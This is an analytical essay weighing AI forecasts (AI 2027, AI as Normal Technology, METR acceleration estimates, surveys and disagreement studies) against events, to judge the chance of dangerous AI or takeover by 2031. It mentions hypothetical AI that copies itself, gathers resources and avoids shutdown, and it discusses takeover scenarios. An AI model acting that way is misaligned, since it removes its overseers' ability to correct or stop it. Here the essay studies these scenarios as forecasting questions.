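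In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded the scenario itself, estimating that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Programming scores and AI's contribution to research were behind, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. With more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depends on how the measures are weighted. The scenario also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened, and overestimated public attention to AI.

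The lower grade, 65%, matters more for the near-term question. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which is still inside the five-year window. Progress about a third slower than the scenario's is therefore not enough reason on its own to expect nothing dangerous by 2031.

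### How *AI as Normal Technology* has answered events

*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, came out in the same month from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors. In their view, the main hurdles come between an invention and its effects, because companies must build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators, which takes time however capable the models are.

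The thesis that AI is a normal technology makes few claims about benchmark scores, so fast progress on them does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor have applied the same rule even when it lost them support. After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that readers won over by the launch might have misunderstood the thesis.

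The economic part has held up fairly well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that followed the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed in May that growth and unemployment looked ordinary. Thompson did not extend this to safety, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the economic argument doesn't transfer directly, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, they rely instead on society's ability to strengthen its defences.

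They have also examined claims of progress closely. When Google announced that agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, they and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still saw the project as more evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

By July the thesis carried an explicit condition. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. The condition is reasonable, but it excludes the event on which the rapid takeover story depends, so a sceptic can't use the thesis to show that such an event won't happen by 2031. That needs separate evidence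 about AI research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic, published four months later, made a discontinuity harder to treat as a remote possibility.

### Forecasts of the acceleration itself

METR had asked forecasters about such a speed-up in advance. In a 2025 pilot, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

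These numbers are hard to compare with METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. That finding covers one company and comes mainly from benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and converting those scores into effective compute requires an estimate of how much compute each extra point represents. The starting point matters even more, because METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when the industry as a whole was already improving almost twice as fast as before. A doubling alone is below the pilot's threshold, but measured against the earlier years it would be nearly a fourfold acceleration, which is above the threshold.

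Even a clear result would be only weak evidence for one group over the other. If the threefold acceleration happens, the odds shift by a factor of 2.5 (20/8) in favour of the experts. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 1.15 (92/80) in favour of the superforecasters.

Another weakness of surveys of AI researchers is that small changes in wording shift the answers by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For every *occupation*, respondents gave 2116, a 69-year gap that anyone citing either date as the experts' view of a hurdle has to explain.

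### Where the two sides part

If track records can't settle the matter, it may help to find out what people disagree about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the sources of their dispute. Eleven participants were worried about AI, and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. After eight weeks neither group had moved much towards the other, and the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

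The groups then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. But when the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could do such harm, and technical hurdles matter to that timing.

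The study is good evidence that the disagreement persists through long, informed discussion. It can't show which group is right, and because the organisers chose people who disagreed, it doesn't show how common either view is.

A much larger sample points to similar causes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. They found 209 conclusions on existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked in each pair for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

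| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: how one thing leads to another | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast: what will be true | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual: what is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions explain the rest of the disagreement. The two sides mostly accept the same present facts and agree that extinction would be terrible, but their predictions differ. One of the optimists' main arguments, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

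Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. However, one host chose the guests, and most of them never debated each other, so the language models inferred the disagreements. Koçak and colleagues also did not judge whether any argument was sound. Their results suggest that new evidence about AI capabilities could directly test the forecasts but would help less with the causal questions, such as whether defensive AI systems could contain a hostile one.

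### From capability forecasts to takeover

No AI takeover has happened so far, which favours neither side and means nobody has a track record of predicting one. If the worried group's 20% estimate is spread evenly over the years to 2100, only about 2% falls before the end of 2031, so neither group would be surprised if humans were still in control in 2032.

The capability record bears only on the hurdle argument's premise that developers will very probably not overcome the hurdle in time. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about AI's direction with one about its speed and scale. The past two years support the enthusiasts' view of direction. They also support the enthusiasts' view of speed for mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check, but much less for physical work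 or changes to the whole economy.

A sceptic whose case rests on a checkable hurdle should therefore be less confident than before. Being 95% sure that the hurdle will hold lowers a 40% forecast of dangerous AI to 2%. If the record reduces that confidence to 80%, the forecast becomes 8%, which few people would call negligible. A sceptic who points to the need for factories, robots or a lasting hold on power has less reason to change the estimate, because the recent forecasts hardly tested those hurdles.
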